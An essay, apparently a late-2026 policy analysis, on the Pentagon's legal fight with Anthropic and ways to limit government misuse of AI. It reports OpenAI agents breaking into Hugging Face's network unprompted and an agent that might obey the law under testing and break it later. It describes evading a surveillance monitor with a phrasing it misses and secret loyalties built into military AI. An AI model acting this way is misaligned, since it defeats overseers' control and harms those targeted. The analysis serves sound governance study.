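Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and permanently struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair hearing and had gone beyond the law, which covers sabotage by an adversary. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the whole technical case rested on a four-page memo by Michael.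 He claimed in it that Anthropic could secretly reach its models after delivery, but the government later dropped that claim. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing using Mythos in sensitive work, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought Anthropic might sabotage them (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*).

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that a supplier who trains restrictions into a model manipulates it, whatever the motive. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. ABC News' *Federal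 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

Under the majority's reading, every AI supplier poses the risk, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon can choose which suppliers to exclude. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

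Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the designation remains in force and allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems, though the rest of the federal government may still buy it.

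Together, the rulings protect a company that criticises the government's use of AI, but not one that refuses to sell on the government's terms. The cost of refusing is hard to estimate. Anthropic's executives spoke of losing billions of dollars, while the appeals court saw some evidence that the company had gained business from its stand. The same label could ruin a small supplier that sells mainly to defence contractors, so such a supplier would probably give way.

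### Who should decide which uses are lawful

After an early ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, summarized the government's case by saying that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company" (Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026)). Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. If each supplier set its own rules for military use, an officer might have to check several contracts before acting, and a model might refuse in the middle of an operation.

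This worry had some basis. The appeals court found that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms covered an operation already under way abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

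He points out in reply that, under current American law, the government can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life at little cost. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about police tracking a car, Justice Samuel Alito similarly wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical rather than legal. An agency that promises only to obey the law could still use AI for this kind of surveillance.

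Blanche also overlooks that Congress is elected too. In practice, a contract for all lawful uses lets the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. A vendor's refusal doesn't stop the government from doing anything, since it can buy elsewhere, and Judge Lin said plainly that it may. The government is right that a company is poorly suited to decide how far the state may watch its citizens. That is a reason for Congress to decide, and until it does, a supplier's terms may be the only limit in force.

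Those terms are weak protection for the people they are meant to help. A citizen is not a party to OpenAI's contract with an agency, and would probably never find out if the agency breached it by watching them.

### Limits built into the model

Barak thinks people spent too much time on the wording of OpenAI's contract, and that the true test is whether the company can build safeguards that stop misuse and monitoring that detects it. He argues that neither has to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because surveillance on that scale takes so many requests.

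Suppose, for example, that a monitor has a 1% chance of noticing each improper request. An official who makes one request to spy on a journalist has a 99% chance of escaping notice, but an official who makes a separate request for each of 1,000 people has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

This holds only if the monitor's mistakes are independent. If officials find one phrasing of the task that the monitor always misses, they can use it a million times. They could also ask the model once to write a program that sorts the data, then run the program without the model. The warning also has to reach somebody who can object. That could be OpenAI's engineers, but the government decides whether they keep their security clearances.

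A more ambitious approach would make the model itself refuse to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. Such agents would refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge wants them. The law already holds people to this standard, since an employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders has still committed fraud. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that somebody should verify this behaviour before a government gives agents any of its power.

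When a state replaces clerks with AI agents trained only to obey, it loses people who can refuse an illegal order. The proposal would restore part of that check. Requiring agents to follow the law is also easier to defend in public than requiring them to follow a company's values, because legislatures made the law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions whether developers can train AI agents to follow the law reliably with current methods. An agent might obey the law while testers watch and break it later. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's network without being told to, an act that would be a crime for a person.

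Disputed law is harder still, even for a perfectly reliable agent. Suppose an AI clerk at the Pentagon had been told in mid-April 2026 to enforce both of Hegseth's orders against Anthropic. A judge in California had blocked one order, and the court in Washington had declined to block the other, so the clerk should have enforced only the second. The facts were nearly identical, and the right answer for each order could still have changed on appeal.

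A developer has to choose what the agent does when the law is unclear. If it follows the agency's lawyers, the executive can get it to treat anything as lawful by writing a memo. If it refuses whenever the law is unclear, it will often obstruct officials who are acting lawfully, and they will look for another supplier. It could stop and refer the question to a court or an independent official, which seems best when there is time, but there may not be in a battle or a riot. Forethought describes a scenario in which developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first, and some of the robots follow an illegal order in a crisis.

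Some abuses also break no law that the agent can see, such as a tax audit of someone officials chose for political reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues' approach would do little about these abuses, or about purchased data, as long as the law permits them.

The developer, or a government that holds the weights, can remove a built-in limit by retraining the model. A law barring agencies from using AI agents without such limits would be harder to undo quietly.

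### Several suppliers and no single commander

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that the armed forces should buy their AI from more than one provider, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage if one of them has built a secret loyalty into its systems. If each supplier has an independent 2% chance of having done so (an invented figure), relying on one supplier carries a 2% chance that the whole force is compromised. With five equal suppliers, the chance that most of the force is compromised falls to about 1 in 13,000, but the chance that at least a fifth of it is compromised rises to nearly 10%.

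Dividing an automated army among five suppliers could make matters worse if a fifth of it is enough for a coup. Davidson has suggested that 10% might win if the rest did nothing. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the other systems are designed to resist an illegal attack, or at least to defend the institutions under threat. The suppliers also have to be independent, because five companies that trained on one another's outputs, or that all connect through a single contractor's software, could share a flaw.

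Having several suppliers does not protect against open loyalty, because the president would still control the whole force if all five companies built machines that obey him. It also makes it harder for any one supplier to insist on limits in its contract. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and the next company to ask for limits knows this. The effect would be smaller if every supplier insisted on the same terms, but competitors who agreed to do so might face legal challenges under competition law.

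The cap on what one person may direct deals with open loyalty more directly. Engineers could build it into the command software, so that orders above a certain size, or any order to deploy inside the country, need approval from several people who don't owe their jobs to the same superior. The size is hard to set. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, perhaps two or three thousand soldiers, which is about 0.2% of the American armed forces on active duty. A cap low enough to prevent a coup might be too low to fight a war, so a lower cap for domestic use makes more sense than a single cap.

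In the United States, the rule would also face a constitutional objection, because the president is commander-in-chief of the armed forces. Congress could refuse to fund systems that lack the control. A president who wanted to remove it would then need to have engineers rebuild the software, which would take time and might attract attention.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed limits on the way to seizing power, but says that no leader can remove some of them alone, including "technically enforced terms of service". The events of 2026 cast some doubt on this, because Hegseth could drop Claude even though he could not remove Anthropic's safeguards from it.

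### Surveillance law

A statute binds every supplier and agency, and a new defence secretary can't cancel it. But American law has a large gap where the government buys data instead of demanding it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling applied to location data it bought from brokers.

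The main federal bill to close this gap is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it before that Congress ended. Amodei still described the purchases as legal in February 2026. Montana closed the gap for its own state and local agencies in 2025, but this does not affect the Pentagon or the FBI. A Senate bill that The Vanguard USA mentions would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. It would help investigators after an accident but would not limit whom the government may watch.

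A ban on purchases would also not cover records that agencies already hold lawfully, such as tax returns and visa files. A law written with AI in mind would have to restrict combining records as well as collecting them. For example, it could require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to compile a profile of a named American from several databases, and to keep a record of every such search.

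Someone would also have to enforce any legal limits on surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The government keeps that proof secret. Unless Congress gives people another way to sue, there may be no one who can enforce even strict limits on surveillance.

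### Oversight of classified systems

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a lawyer for the National Security Council, describes the underlying problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). An AI model is one black box, because people can't fully explain how it reaches its answers. Classified operations are another, because outsiders can't see what the government does in them. When an agency uses AI in secret, the public can't see the decision, and even officials with clearance may be unable to learn the reasons for it.

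Overseeing a classified AI system requires both access to it and an understanding of how it reaches its results. A legislator with every clearance can learn that a system put a man on a target list and still not know why, while a university team that understands such models well can't examine this one because it is classified.

American law on covert action offers a partial precedent. The president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in extraordinary cases only eight congressional leaders. Congress could require similar notice before an agency uses an AI model stronger than those the public can use to choose targets or search Americans' data. The committees would need the model's test results and a protected log of how the agency used it.

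Notifying legislators has not been enough in the past. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff. Legislators would find government uses of AI even harder to evaluate, so a law requiring notice should also guarantee them technical staff with security clearances.

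If a company's engineers work alongside government users, the company can see some of what legislators can't. Barak wants AI developers to track the risk of mass surveillance and similar abuses as they track the risk of biological weapons, with tests and published procedures, even if the results stay secret. Staff could then point to a standard when they object to how a government uses AI, although that government would be their employer's customer.

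### The White House accord

The agreement on AI safety that drew most attention in 2026 does not deal with any of this. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
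- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no legal requirements. There is also no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord's text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

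On 3 December, the companies accepted dates for these layers. Besides hiring its auditor, each company is to form the internal team and announce how its controls will work by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, which is also the target date for the board committee's review (CNA).

These duties all fall on companies. The president also signed the accord, but the government promised nothing about its own surveillance, weapons or hacking. The rule against hacking in "unintended ways" would not cover an NSA operation, because the agency would intend it. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio made a narrower version of this complaint, saying that the accord pays too little attention to what happens once a system is running inside an agency.

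The audits could still help a little if they covered the versions that companies make for the government. An auditor who found that a model for the Pentagon had lost its safeguards against surveillance would at least have to tell the company's board. The auditor would need a security clearance and records of changes to the model, and the accord guarantees neither.

### Signs that the limits are failing

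Limits on government rarely disappear in a single announcement. Several earlier failures left traces that outsiders could have noticed, or did notice too late.

Officials may reinterpret a law in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the basis for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, covered only records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 a secret court began accepting that nearly every American's calls were relevant, and a public appeals court didn't reject that reading until 2015. If an agency promises to stay within the law but won't publish its legal opinions, outsiders can't tell what it has promised to do.

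A company can waive the terms of its contract, so they can lapse without either side breaking them. Such waivers are hard to track because a section of OpenAI's agreement is blacked out and Google is reportedly willing to adjust its safety settings. Outsiders can, however, check OpenAI's promise to announce any work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. If reports of such work appear and OpenAI has announced nothing, it has not kept that promise.

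Empty oversight posts are easier to see. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. That left the board with one member, and it needs three to make decisions. The same month he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The government's AI testing centre, which stopped publishing its research in 2026, also had no permanent leader. A vacancy of a few weeks matters little, but one that lasts while an agency is putting new AI into use leaves nobody to review it.

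Exemptions can also outlive the emergency that justified them. The national emergency that President Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was meant to last a year, and presidents were still renewing it in 2025. The law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic has an exception for urgent cases, which lets the Pentagon act first and hear the company's side later. Hegseth invoked it during a negotiation that his own official thought was nearly finished, and the appeals court accepted this. If agencies begin to claim urgency in most cases, companies will usually be heard only after the government has acted.
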